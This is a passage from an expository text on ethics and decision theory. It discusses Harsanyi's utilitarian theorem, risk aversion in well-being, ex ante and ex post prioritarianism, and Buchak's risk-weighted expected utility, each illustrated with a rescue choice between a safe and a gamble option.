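If each person's utility is the square root of her well-being, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is prioritarian about well-being, like the planner in the first section who preferred 8 and 8 to 1 and 16. Dietrich shows that this happens whenever everyone is equally averse to risk in well-being, and he finds it ironic that this effectively makes Harsanyi, a dedicated utilitarian, a prioritarian.

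Harsanyi's defenders can deny, as Broome does, that there is a separate quantity for utility to misrepresent. They can also accept that there is one and argue that utility must still match it. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) compares von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with a scale named after Franz Alt, which rests on comparisons between improvements, such as whether Ann gains more from one change than from another. Suppose society should rank sure outcomes by the sum of people's Alt utilities. Harsanyi's theorem implies that it also ranks them by a sum of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If there are enough possible outcomes, essentially only one set of utility scales can represent a ranking as a sum, so each person's two scales can differ only in their zero points and in a change of unit that is the same for everyone. Bernoulli's hypothesis then follows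 from the other premises, and anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

We therefore cannot hold all three of these claims: total well-being ranks sure outcomes, Harsanyi's premises hold, and people may be averse to risk in their own well-being. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* treats this as a problem for Harsanyi, because someone who acts for society should be more careful than someone who acts only for herself, and under his condition society cannot be more risk-averse than its members. But in the rescue, a planner who chooses S out of this extra care lowers everyone's chance of living from 50% to 40%.

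### Two steps from money to utility

If well-being is a separate quantity from utility, a person's utility depends on both their well-being and their attitude to risk in it. The decision analysts James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin (1982) and David Bell and Howard Raiffa (1988) separated the two by writing *u*(*x*) = *g*(*v*(*x*)), where *v* gives the value of each outcome, measured without gambles, and *g* represents the person's attitude to risk in that value. Bernoulli's hypothesis is that *g* is a straight line. If *g* is concave, the person is intrinsically risk-averse.

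Suppose Ann's utility for money is its square root, so an even chance of £10,000 or £40,000 is as good to her as £22,500 for certain. The table shows three ways this utility curve could arise. The units of well-being are arbitrary and differ between rows.

| Source of the curve | Well-being from £*m* | *g* | Average well-being from the gamble | Well-being from £22,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing welfare alone | √*m* | *v* | 150 | 150 |
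| Intrinsic risk aversion alone | *m* | √*v* | 25,000 | 22,500 |
| A mixture | *m*^(3/4) | *v*^(2/3) | 1,914 | 1,837 |

In the first row, Ann gives up no well-being to avoid the gamble. In the second, each extra pound adds the same amount to her well-being, and she gives up a tenth of her expected well-being. In the third, she gives up about 4%. Dietrich adds a stranger case, in which each extra pound adds more well-being than the one before, but the person dislikes risk so strongly that her utility for money is still concave. We could not distinguish these cases by observing choices between gambles on money.

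People can tell whether they are refusing a bet because they dislike risk or because they value extra goods less. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, retell a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a book he loves. He refuses to exchange it for an even chance of three copies or none, and a decision analyst concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler objects that he has trained himself to be neutral about risk, and that a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him. Someone else might refuse the same bet because they dislike gambling.

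Decision theorists sometimes reply that utility only summarises choices, so people's reasons for choosing don't matter. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that we also use utilities to explain what people do and to advise governments, and an adviser needs utilities that exist before the choice she recommends. They concede that Hansson's complaint is arguably meaningless unless someone can measure utility without assuming anything about attitudes to risk.

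### Measuring value with a yardstick

Alaoui and Penta imagine two scientists who watch a person refuse risky bets and disagree about why. To settle the matter, the scientists need a second good with which to measure the value of money, and it must meet two conditions. When no risk is involved, the person must rank combinations of *m* pounds and *y* units of the good by *f*(*m*) + *y*, so that *f*(*m*) is the value of *m* pounds in units of the good. The amount of the good she has must also never change her choices between gambles on money.

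Given the expected utility axioms, her utility must then be *g*(*f*(*m*) + *y*), where *g* is either linear or exponential, because adding *y* moves every outcome of a gamble by the same distance, as it did for the planner with a fixed number of people already safe. If *g* has a constant risk aversion of α, Pratt's measure for the whole utility function at *m* pounds is α*f* ′(*m*) plus Pratt's measure for *f*. When *f* is the logarithm, the sum is (1 + α)/*m*. Two people can therefore value money identically but accept different gambles because their α differs. Alaoui and Penta present this as a correction to the economist Menahem Yaari, who thought expected utility theory leaves attitudes to risk and to wealth "forever bonded together".

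The test also separates two of the planners in the first section. One takes the square root of lives saved and then adds wetlands, so her *f* is curved and she does not value lives linearly. The other applies a curve to the total, so she always trades one life for one wetland. Her *f* is a straight line, and all her caution comes from *g*. If *g* is exponential, wetlands meet both conditions. If *g* is a square root, wetlands fail the second, because a planner who already has many wetlands switches from S to G.

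It is less clear whether anyone can carry out the test on a whole life. Alaoui and Penta say that a version of it applies naturally to profit-maximising firms, and that for individuals a suitable commodity could stand in for the ideal yardstick. But most things that make a life better, such as good health, also change how much money is worth to the person living it. The yardstick also compares values only within one person's life, whereas Harsanyi's sum needs a scale on which Ann's gains and Bob's can be added.

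### Reading well-being off the utility curve

Dietrich tries to recover well-being from choices between gambles alone, without a second good. The first of his three assumptions is that a person's attitude to risk in well-being is constant. If an even chance of well-being 1 or 2 is as good for her as a sure 1.4, then an even chance of 2 or 3 is as good as a sure 2.4. The corresponding assumption about money is implausible. Someone who owns nothing may find an even chance of $0 or $10,000 only as good as $2,000, but if she already had $100,000, she would want far more than $2,000 in place of the same gamble. Dietrich explains that the gamble puts much less of her well-being at risk in the second case.

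This assumption again makes *g* linear or exponential. If *U* is utility and *W* is well-being, then *W* = log(ρ*U* + 1)/ρ, where ρ is negative for someone averse to risk in well-being and positive for someone who seeks it. If ρ is zero, *W* equals *U*.

The second assumption, which determines ρ, is that every level of well-being is possible, however good or bad. Suppose Ann's utility has an upper limit that it never reaches. Her well-being must still rise without limit, and the formula allows that only if ρ*U* + 1 falls to zero as *U* approaches its limit. So ρ must be −1 divided by the limit, and Ann is averse to risk in well-being. If her utility has a lower limit instead, she seeks such risk. If it has neither, she is neutral about such risk, as Bernoulli held.

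The third assumption is a convention that sets well-being to 0 and marginal well-being to 1 at a reference point such as the poverty line. Dietrich admits that this is far from harmless, because it treats everyone as alike at that point.

With a reference point of £10,000, Dietrich's formula turns Ann's square-root utility into a well-being of 10,000 × log(*m*/10,000). The gamble between £10,000 and £40,000 then gives her an average well-being of 6,931, while the £22,500 that she finds equally good gives her 8,109. So she seeks risk in well-being, although she is averse to risk in money. Someone whose utility is −1/*m* has the same well-being from each amount, but he finds the gamble only as good as £16,000, which gives him a well-being of 4,700, so he is averse to risk in well-being. Dietrich's measure of well-being is logarithmic for the whole family of utility functions to which these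 two belong, whatever the degree of risk aversion.

When utility is an exponential function of a quantity that has no upper or lower bound, the same formula gives a well-being equal to the quantity itself. This result suits a cautious planner, because it means that she values the total linearly and merely dislikes risk. However, Dietrich doubts that his assumptions automatically carry over from a person to a society.

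A more serious difficulty is that ρ depends on the limits of utility, which no experiment can observe. Suppose a square-root utility function fits Ann's choices for every amount between £1 and £1 trillion. Above £1 trillion her utility levels off, and below £1 it falls without limit. The formula now makes her slightly averse to risk in well-being, and over ordinary incomes her well-being follows the square root almost exactly. Her well-being with £40,000 is therefore about 20,000 instead of 13,863, and the difference comes from her preferences about gambles that nobody will ever offer her.

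### Whose attitude to risk counts

Suppose nevertheless that we can measure well-being, and that people are averse to risk in it. Dietrich compares several ways for a utilitarian to proceed. One is to add up expected well-being and ignore people's attitudes to risk. A utilitarian who does this will choose G over the sure option that leaves everyone injured, even if all hundred people prefer the sure option.

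She can instead find the sure level of well-being that each person considers as good as their prospect, and add up those levels. This respects the Pareto principle but conflicts with expected utility theory. If *g* is exponential and gives Ann a utility of 0.9 for a life 60% as good, an even chance of living is worth as much to her as a sure life 19% as good. If Bob were equally cautious, saving either of them for sure would score 1, but a coin toss between them would score 0.39. Diamond wanted the toss to be better than either sure outcome, but this rule makes it much worse.

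Dietrich's own proposal is risk-impartial utilitarianism, in which society ranks sure outcomes by total well-being and applies the average of its members' risk attitudes to that total. He presents this as fairer than forcing risk neutrality on cautious people. If all hundred people in the rescue were as cautious as Ann, society would find G only as good as a sure total of 0.2 units of well-being, a fifth of one life. Even if they were almost neutral, valuing an even chance of living at 49.8% of a sure life, society would choose S, although everyone has a better chance of living under G. The variance of the total under G is 10,000 times the variance of one person's fate, so a risk-aversion constant that implies mild caution about one life implies great caution about a hundred.

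Dietrich also argues that Harsanyi tacitly assumed that society is neutral to risk in its own welfare. Harsanyi's premises determine only how society ranks gambles. A sum of expected utilities represents that ranking, but so does the product of their exponentials, as Weymark pointed out. Society is neutral to risk in social welfare if social welfare is the sum, and averse to it if social welfare is the product. Dietrich therefore adds neutrality as a third premise. He proves that, when people's fates can occur in any combination, the three premises together are equivalent to social welfare being the sum. The choice of formula matters for saying how much better one outcome is than another, but not for choosing between options, because both formulas rank them the same way.

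Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, argues that the conflict between respecting people's attitudes to risk and judging outcomes by well-being goes beyond utilitarianism. Two patients have a well-being of 0. One medicine will raise one of them to 10 and leave the other at 0, and each patient is equally likely to be the one who benefits. Another medicine will raise both to 5 for certain. If both patients seek risk, they prefer the first medicine, so it is better by the Pareto principle. It can be better only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than 5 each, and since those outcomes are equally good, both must be. If both patients are averse to risk, the same reasoning makes 5 each better than 10 and 0. The ranking reverses even though the well-being in each outcome is the same. So if well-being is all that matters in judging outcomes, we must sometimes override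 what everyone prefers.

Cibinel applies the Pareto principle only to people who are rational, share the planner's evidence and know what is good for them, so their preferences are hard to dismiss as mistaken. He argues that theories that respect these preferences either neglect well-being in at least one important way or give some people priority because of their attitudes to risk, even when nobody faces any risk. Dietrich reports that Cibinel has since defended a view of the second kind, called the risk priority view. It keeps Harsanyi's sum of utilities but interprets each person's utility as her well-being transformed by her own attitude to risk.

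Suppose that the injury would leave either Ann or Bob with a life 60% as good, and that we accept the scale on which both have a utility of 0 for dying and 1 for surviving unharmed. If both are dying and we can save only one, who will be injured, saving Ann adds more to the sum of utilities (0.9, against 0.6 for Bob). If both are injured and we can heal only one, healing Bob adds more (0.4, against 0.1 for Ann). In each case they would gain the same amount of well-being, so it seems arbitrary to choose between them by their attitudes to gambling.

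One defence of the rule is that Ann and Bob would both have agreed to it in advance. Suppose there is one chance in four that they will both be dying and three in four that they will both be injured. If we toss a coin in both cases, Ann's expected utility is 0.825 and Bob's is 0.675. If we follow the rule, Ann is certain to survive with the injury, which she values at 0.9, and Bob has a 75% chance of surviving unharmed, which he values at 0.75, so both prefer the rule. The defence is weaker if the agreement is only imaginary. When Bob is dying and we save Ann because she is more cautious, he loses his life under a bargain he never made, and he may never have had the chance of healing that was meant to compensate him.

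All of this requires a scale of well-being that we can compare between people and that doesn't depend on gambles. Cibinel assumes such a scale. Someone who accepts Broome's view can reject the argument at that step, because on that view nobody could be averse to risk in well-being. The risk priority view also requires comparing the utilities of people with different attitudes to risk. Giving Ann and Bob the same 0 and 1 was a choice, and a different choice could favour Bob in both cases.

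### Desires about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley give up the assumption that a person cares only about final outcomes. In their view, an attitude to risk is a desire about how chances are distributed. Ann can want to survive and also want not to have been in great danger, and both desires affect how good a gamble is to her. Other philosophers have proposed a separate function that changes the weight of probabilities. Stefánsson and Bradley reject this approach because it makes attitudes to risk entirely separate from desires.

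On this account, a planner can value lives linearly and still choose S, because she also dislikes exposing a hundred people to an even chance of death. She prefers S if she counts that exposure as worse than ten deaths. Suppose she counts it as equal to 12 deaths. If everyone survives under G, she scores the result at 88, so she would rather have 90 survivors who had never been in that danger than 100 who had. Her attitude to risk therefore affects how she ranks outcomes, which makes it harder to defend, since ten more people are alive in the outcome she ranks lower.

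To measure such desires, Stefánsson and Bradley extend the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns a desirability to any proposition that might be true, including propositions about objective chances. A 50% chance of a good outcome need not be half as desirable as the outcome. The scale comes instead from the rule that a proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it might be true, weighted by how strongly the person believes in each. Measuring utility this way requires no assumption about the person's attitude to objective chances, but it does require that she be neutral about her own uncertainty. Someone who is cautious whenever she doesn't know what will happen, whether or not there are objective chances, can make Hansson's complaint again.

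## Priority to the worse off when outcomes are uncertain

The same square root function that makes Ann cautious about money also makes a prioritarian planner prefer welfare levels of 8 and 8 to levels of 1 and 16. This preference alone doesn't show that anyone who cares especially about the badly off should also be cautious about risky rescues and choose S.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as the view that ranks outcomes by Σ *g*(*wᵢ*), where *wᵢ* is the lifetime well-being of person *i* and *g* is an increasing, strictly concave function. If *g* is the square root, raising someone from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the sum, while raising someone from 16 to 19 adds only 0.36. Since *g* can be more or less concave, prioritarianism is a family of views. Derek Parfit, whose 1991 lecture drew philosophers' attention to it, used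 an example from Thomas Nagel about a family choosing where to live. In the city, a healthy child would have a well-being of 20 and a sick child, who could get treatment there, would have 10. In the suburbs, the healthy child would have 25 and the sick child 9. Adding up well-being favours the suburbs by 34 to 30, and so does the square root, by 8 to 7.63. The more concave function *g*(*w*) = −1/*w* narrowly favours the city.

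Only people's absolute levels of welfare matter on this view. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

### Priority without risk

Priority to the worse off is easily confused with risk aversion because the arithmetic is the same. The average of √1 and √16 is 2.5, whether 1 and 16 are the well-being levels of two people or two equally likely results for one person. Someone might rank societies by imagining, as Harsanyi proposed, that she has an equal chance of being anyone in them. If she is averse to risk in her own well-being, she will rank them exactly as a prioritarian does. Under Lara Buchak's more cautious rule, the priority a person gets depends instead on how their well-being ranks against other people's.

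But a prioritarian need not rely on imagined gambles. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, rejects them as a justification. If someone imposes a great burden on you to give small benefits to many people who are better off, they cannot justify it by saying that you might rationally have accepted the risk before you knew who you would be.

The simplest way to tell the two attitudes apart is to look at choices between certain outcomes. A prioritarian may prefer the one with less total well-being, but a planner who applies the square root to total well-being never does, because the square root changes only her choices under risk.

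### Before or after the gamble

Prioritarians agree on how to rank outcomes but not on how to rank gambles. Ex post prioritarians apply a function *g* to each person's well-being in every possible outcome, add up the results, and then take the probability-weighted average of the sums, which gives E[Σ *g*(*wᵢ*)]. Ex ante prioritarians apply *g* to each person's expected well-being and then add up the results, which gives Σ *g*(E[*wᵢ*]).

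Suppose that our choice affects only Carol, who can have a well-being of 50 for sure or an even chance of 0 or 110. If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, the gamble is better for her, because its average is 55. With the square root, the ex post rule gives the sure 50 a score of 7.07 and the gamble a score of 5.24. It therefore favours the sure 50 against Carol's own interest, and would favour even a sure 28 over the gamble. With a gentler curve, the ex post rule can favour the gamble. If *g* is a power of *w*, it does so once the exponent is above about 0.88. The ex ante rule favours the gamble whatever the curve, because *g*(55) is greater than *g*(50).

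When two people are involved, an ex ante prioritarian can knowingly choose an option whose outcome is certain to be worse, by her own standards, than that of the alternative. Suppose a coin toss will leave Ann at 80 and Bob at 20, or the reverse, and the alternative is to give each of them 49 for sure. Each has an expected well-being of 50 from the toss, so the ex ante rule favours it. But whichever way the coin lands, the outcome scores √80 + √20 ≈ 13.42, while 49 each scores 14.

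She can also end up making everyone worse off. Once the coin has landed there is no more risk, so if someone offers to replace 80 and 20 with 48 each, she accepts, because 48 each scores 13.86. Ann and Bob end up with 48 each, although they could have had 49 each from the start. A planner who foresaw the offer would avoid this by refusing the toss, but then she would be going against her own ranking of the two original options.

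The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar example to show that no extension of prioritarianism to risk can avoid both problems. If the sure option gives Ann and Bob 50 each instead of 49, it is as good as the toss for each of them, so the Pareto principle implies that the two options are equally good. But for a prioritarian, 50 each is better than 80 and 20 whichever way the coin lands, so dominance implies that the sure option is better. The ex post rule satisfies dominance and violates the Pareto principle, while the ex ante rule does the opposite.

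According to Parfit, Wlodek Rabinowicz was the first to point out that priority conflicts with the Pareto principle for gambles. *Prioritarianism for Prospects* (Rabinowicz 2002) discusses the conflict through John Broome's version of Harsanyi's theorem, which seems to rule out priority if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true. Broome had suggested that prioritarians should deny the hypothesis, but Rabinowicz thought they should keep it and give up the Pareto principle, accepting that what is best for a person and what is morally best may differ.

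### Saving equal lives

Neither version of the view supports S when the hundred people are alike. Suppose each would have a well-being of *w* if rescued and 0 otherwise. G already came out ahead in this case with the square root. Under the ex post rule it does so with any other curve too, because its lead is 10 × (*g*(*w*) − *g*(0)), which is positive however sharply *g* bends. G is also as good as saving 50 people for sure under this rule, so the rule is risk-neutral about the number of lives. Saving the hundredth person counts as much as saving the first, because both would otherwise be at the same level.

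The ex ante rule gives G a score of 100*g*(0.5*w*). If the planner chooses the 40 survivors of S by lot, S scores only 100*g*(0.4*w*). If everyone knows who the 40 are, S scores even less. Because *g* is concave, 100*g*(0.5*w*) is greater than 50*g*(*w*) + 50*g*(0), so G would beat even saving 50 known people. With the square root and *w* = 1, G scores 70.7, S by lot 63.2, and S with known survivors 40. A planner using this rule would even prefer a 20% chance of saving everyone, which scores 44.7, to saving 40 known people for sure. She would take on more risk in the number saved and give up half of the expected lives saved in order to spread the chances.

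Parfit, the best-known defender of priority to the worse off, also uses the expected number of lives saved as a rough guide to how good a rescue is. He prefers an even chance of saving eight people to a one in three chance of saving nine, because the first saves four people in expectation and the second saves three.

The table shows the choices of four planners, who use the square root wherever they apply a curve. Carol is the only person in her case.

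| Planner | 8 and 8, or 1 and 16 | Carol: sure 50, or even chance of 0 or 110 | S or G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up well-being, risk-neutral | 1 and 16 | Gamble | G |
| Ex post prioritarian | 8 and 8 | Sure 50 | G |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 8 and 8 | Gamble | G |
| Square root of the total | 1 and 16 | Sure 50 | S |

The ex post prioritarian is cautious about how well each person fares. In the version of the rescue where a third option leaves all hundred people alive but with lives 40% as good, she values that option at 63.2 and G at 50. She would choose the third option even if everyone in danger were risk-neutral about their own well-being and preferred G.

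Priority can also favour S if the people differ. Suppose that the 40 people S would save are young, with a lifetime well-being of 10 if they die now and 50 if they live, while the other 60 are older, with 50 if they die and 80 if they live. G adds 1,700 units of well-being on average and S adds 1,600, but with the square root both prioritarian rules favour S. The ex post rule would favour saving just the young people over G even if the chance of success were 90% rather than certain, because they start from a lower level and have more to gain.

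### One person with two possible futures

Carol's case has a more realistic medical counterpart. Anandi is about to develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and her doctors must treat her before they know which. One treatment would leave her with a well-being of 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight, and the other would leave her with 2 or 10. The second has the higher expected well-being, 6 instead of 5.5. But the ex post rule, using the square root of well-being, ranks the first higher, with an expected value of 2.32 compared with 2.29.

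Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue that the doctors could justify the second treatment to Anandi by her own interests, because the possible loss and the larger possible gain are both hers. If one patient were certain to have the severe impairment and another the slight one, the doctors could not justify the second treatment to the first patient in this way, because the gain would go to somebody else. The ex post rule compares the same four numbers in both cases, so it must recommend the same treatment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that it ignores the separateness of persons. The ex ante rule avoids this objection, since it favours the second treatment for Anandi and the first when there are two patients.

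Parfit answers with a case between these two. Either Tom is at 10 and Ted at 80, or the reverse, and we don't know which. We can raise the worse-off man from 10 to 20, or the better-off man from 80 to 91. Otsuka thinks we should help the worse-off man, even though helping the better-off man gives each of them half a unit more on average. But Tom's prospects are the same as they would be if Ted were not involved. If we choose the larger benefit and Tom turns out to be at 10, we could tell him, with or without Ted there, that we had acted in his interests. Parfit asks why this should satisfy Tom when he is alone if it does not when Ted is there.

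One reply, which Parfit does not accept, is that when Ted is there, Tom can complain that someone much better off received a benefit in place of him, but when Tom is alone, nobody gained at his expense. The dispute is therefore about where the priority comes from. If it comes from weighing one person's claim against another's, it has no place in a case with one person, but if it comes from how badly off someone is, the number of people shouldn't matter. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the second view, since it seems more urgent to give a child five units of well-being if his life will otherwise go badly than if it will go well.

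Parfit also defends the cautious treatment more directly. A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient whose wishes are unknown may think it wrong to take some risks that the patient could rationally take for himself. If the patient is awake and prefers the riskier treatment, Parfit thinks the doctor may follow that preference out of respect for his autonomy. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend less on priority, since a guardian might be cautious on someone's behalf without thinking that benefits matter more at lower levels. Such caution would not favour S either, because each person's only risk is death, and G reduces it.

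Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug instead suggest that the ex post rule should apply only where people's interests conflict, which would exclude Anandi's case. It is then unclear what should happen when a second patient has a trivial stake in her treatment. If the doctors must then apply the curve to Anandi's prospects as well, a tiny benefit to a stranger could change which treatment she gets. Thomas Porter, in *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012), is more willing to accept the objection. He argues that priority is a plausible response to the separateness of persons, and that even if it disregards the unity of one person's life, this does not clearly count against it as a view about distributive justice.

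Parfit's own revision counts both outcomes and prospects. Suppose Jack can live to 70 for sure, or have an even chance of living to 60 or 90. The gamble raises his life expectancy to 75. Now suppose Jack bears the risk of dying at 60 instead of 70, while Jill has the chance of living to 90 instead of 70. Jack's life expectancy is then 65 and Jill's is 80. The possible gains and losses are the same, but the second gamble gives Jack a worse prospect, and Parfit thinks this can make it wrong even when the first is permissible.

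He leaves open how much weight each consideration should get, and the simplest mixture has the faults of both rules. If we add the ex ante and ex post scores, using the square root, the coin toss between 80 and 20 scores 27.56. Giving Ann and Bob 49 each scores 28, so the planner refuses the toss although it is better for both of them in expectation, which violates the Pareto principle. Giving them 47 each scores 27.42, so she takes the toss although 47 each would be better however the coin lands, which violates dominance.

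### Is the Pareto principle worth keeping?

The drawback of giving up the Pareto principle is clearest in a case from Ord (2015), *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*. The first option gives two people either 4 each or 100 each, with equal probability. The second gives one of them 36 and the other 49 for sure. If the ex post rule takes the square root of each person's welfare, it scores the first option at 12 and the second at 13. It therefore favours the second, which is more unequal, has a lower expected total (85 instead of 104) and is worse in expectation for both people. Fleurbaey's rule, which averages the equally distributed equivalent across outcomes, favours the first option, scoring it at 52 and the second at 42.25.

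Adler and Holtug reply that prioritarians attach no importance to inequality in itself, so the case should trouble them no more than any other violation of the Pareto principle. This reply is consistent, but many people are drawn to prioritarianism because they dislike unequal outcomes, and they will find it strange to choose 36 and 49 here.

Adler also argues, more broadly, that any view favouring transfers of well-being from the better off to the worse off must choose between dominance and the Pareto principle. The example of Ann and Bob needs only the premise that 50 each is better than 80 and 20, which egalitarians also accept. Utilitarians avoid the choice because they think those two outcomes are equally good. Among rules that are sensitive to distribution, the ex post rule has the further advantage of separability. A planner who uses it can ignore people whom her choice cannot affect,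 but a planner who uses Fleurbaey's rule cannot. Holtug goes further and judges choices by the outcomes they will in fact have. On this view, Anandi's doctors should treat whichever impairment she will develop. This is true, but it does not help them choose, because they do not yet know which one that will be.

### A change of scale

Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism at all. If well-being is measured by *w** = √*w* instead of *w*, the prioritarian who adds up √*w* ranks outcomes by total well-being, as a utilitarian would.

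The usual reply is that the two scales give different sizes for the same benefits. On the original scale, going from 16 to 25 is three times as large a gain as going from 1 to 4. On the new one, the gains are equal. If there is a fact about how large the gains are, at most one scale is right, and we cannot choose a scale just to make the totals fit our moral views. Parfit assumes that there is such a fact, and notes that without it egalitarians could not disagree with utilitarians about outcomes either. Someone who thinks, like Broome, that amounts of good get their meaning only from how we weigh benefits has no independent scale to appeal to.

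David McCarthy (2006) argues in *Utilitarianism and prioritarianism I* that both utilitarianism and prioritarianism presuppose that all correct measures of how good gambles are for a person differ only in their zero and their unit. If that is false, neither theory has a definite quantity to add up or to transform.

McCarthy's *The Priority View* (2017) therefore defines priority without measuring well-being. Suppose that everyone in a population is certain to share the same fate, and that a sure outcome is exactly as good for each person as a gamble. A utilitarian finds the two equally good, but McCarthy's prioritarian prefers the sure outcome. Priority then consists partly in being more cautious than the people affected, which Otsuka and Voorhoeve objected to in the case of one person. McCarthy concludes that the view fails on both ethical and conceptual grounds. Even this version does not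 favour S, because he combines it with anteriority and G gives each person a better chance of living.

Many prioritarians have avoided the question of scale by applying their curve to von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Greaves (2015), in *Antiprioritarianism*, calls this Technical prioritarianism and distinguishes it from the Primitivist kind, which applies the curve to a quantity of well-being that it takes as basic. She treats the two as theories that need separate arguments, and claims that the wish to help the worse off gives no support to the Technical kind. If the injury leaves Ann and Bob both with lives 60% as good, but Ann's caution gives her a utility of 0.9 while Bob's is 0.6, Technical prioritarians treat Bob as worse off and give him priority, even though his life is as good as Ann's and he is only more willing to gamble with it.

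A prioritarian can instead keep an independent scale of well-being and drop Bernoulli's hypothesis. If Carol's own utility is the square root of her well-being, the even chance of 0 or 110 is worth only as much to her as a sure 27.5, so the ex post rule serves her interests by choosing the sure 50. When everyone's utility follows the same curve as *g*, the ex post rule satisfies dominance, separability and the Pareto principle together, while a utilitarian who adds up well-being violates the Pareto principle. Dietrich found that Harsanyi's theorem then supports the prioritarian formula. But on this argument the worse off get priority only because people dislike risk in their own well-being, and they would get none if people were neutral about it.

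## Risk aversion as a weighting of probabilities

So far, planners who preferred S either applied a curve to the number of survivors or disliked the danger itself. A planner can instead value every life equally and put her caution into the decision rule, which turns values and probabilities into a choice. The economist John Quiggin proposed such a rule in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak later developed it into risk-weighted expected utility. Quiggin took the probabilities as given, whereas Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, uses the person's own degrees of belief. She also defends her rule as an account of rational choice, not just of how people behave.

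### The formula

The planner starts with the worst result an option could have and moves up through the better results in order. For each one, she adds the improvement over the result below it, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If the possible numbers of survivors, from worst to best, are *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, and *P*ᵢ is the probability of saving at least *x*ᵢ, the option is worth

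*x*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*x*₂ − *x*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*x*₃ − *x*₂) + …

The function *r* never decreases, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A risk-averse planner has an *r* that gets steeper as *p* rises, such as *r*(*p*) = *p*².

With this function, G is worth 0 + (½)² × 100 = 25. S is worth 40 because it always saves 40 people, so the planner chooses S. Suppose a third rescue saves 20 people with probability ¼, 60 with probability ½ and 100 with probability ¼. It is certain to save 20, has a ¾ chance of saving at least 40 more, and has a ¼ chance of saving another 40 beyond that. It is worth 20 + (¾)² × 40 + (¼)² × 40 = 45, although it saves 60 people on average.

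It matters that *r* applies to the probability of doing at least as well as a given result. If the planner instead squared the probability of each result separately, she would value an even chance of saving 99 or 100 people at 49.75 and prefer saving 50 for certain.

This planner makes the same choices as the planner who takes the square root of the total when the options are a sure number of lives and a single chance of a larger number. Both prefer a chance *p* of saving *x* people to a sure 40 when *p*²*x* is more than 40, which is the same condition as *p*√*x* being more than √40. The two can choose differently when other people are safe whatever happens. With 10,000 people already safe, the square-root planner switched to G, but the planner who weights probabilities adds 10,000 to the value of both options and still prefers S by 15 lives.

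### What the rule gives up

The rule violates independence, the axiom that lets each outcome contribute its own term to the sum. Buchak locates the disagreement in the trade-offs a person will accept between possible results. Suppose a coin toss decides how many people a rescue saves. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the worse side gets three quarters of the weight and the better side one quarter. If heads is the worse side, ten more survivors on heads make up for thirty fewer on tails. If heads is the better side, they make up for only about three fewer.

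Under expected utility theory, the terms on which a planner trades a gain on one side of a coin for a loss on the other cannot depend on which side is worse. Buchak's version requires those terms to stay the same only between gambles that rank the events in the same order. Another of her axioms keeps the planner's beliefs fixed. The planner cares more about what happens if the coin lands on the bad side, but does not think it more likely to land there.

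Buchak's main argument is that values and probabilities are not enough to settle a choice. Two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, and still disagree about whether to secure a moderate outcome or take a risk for a better one. Expected utility theory requires both to choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average value, and she thinks its defenders have to explain why.

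She also appeals to a result by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a person follows expected utility theory and, however rich they are, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Then they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount, and hardly anyone is that cautious. Someone who values money linearly and weights probabilities with *r*(*p*) = *p*² also refuses the small bet, but accepts the large one if the prize is over $3,000.

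The rule can also produce the choices in Allais's problem from the first section if the function is the average of *p* and *p*², though not if it is *p*² alone. With the average, a 33-in-34 chance of £2,500 is worth £2,391, which is less than the sure £2,400. A 33% chance of £2,500 is worth £549, which is more than the £547 for a 34% chance of £2,400. A planner who uses this function values G at 37.5, so she still takes S.

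### Shared outcomes, plans and free information

Suppose there is an even chance that the danger will pass and all hundred people will survive whatever the planner does. If it doesn't pass, S and G work as before. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², S is now worth 40 + ¼ × 60 = 55 and G is worth 9⁄16 × 100 = 56.25, so she switches to G. If there is instead an even chance that a storm will stop whichever rescue she chooses, S is worth 10 and G is worth 6.25, so she stays with S. Her choice therefore depends on what would happen in cases where her choice makes no difference. Buchak replies that a person may reasonably care about features of a gamble as a whole, and the possible escape changes one of these by halving the chance that G ends with nobody alive.

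Uncertainty about people elsewhere causes a similar shift. Suppose that 0, 1,000 or 2,000 people in another region will survive, with equal probability and independently of the rescue. If the planner includes them in the total, S adds 40 to its value and G adds about 41.7, so she takes G. As the number of equally likely and widely spaced possibilities grows, G's contribution approaches 50, its ordinary average. This happens because the other region now mostly determines which results count as bad, so G's two outcomes get nearly equal weight. A planner who counts everyone alive is very uncertain about the total, so weighting probabilities gives her hardly more reason to choose S than the square root did, a problem that exponential utility avoids.

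The rule can also give her a reason to avoid free information. Suppose a forecast will raise G's chance of success to 70% or lower it to 30%, with equal probability. After a good forecast G is worth 49, so she would choose it, and after a bad one she would choose S. Before she hears the forecast, this plan gives her a 35% chance of saving 100 people, a 50% chance of saving 40 and a 15% chance of saving nobody. The plan is worth 0.85² × 40 + 0.35² × 60 = 36.25. If she doesn't listen, she takes S, which is worth 40. So she would rather not hear the forecast, although listening would raise the average number of people she saves from 40 to 55.

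If she can't avoid hearing the forecast, she has a reason to restrict her later choices. She would accept an arrangement that saves 37 people for sure, because 37 is more than 36.25, although she could save 40 by choosing S whichever forecast she hears.

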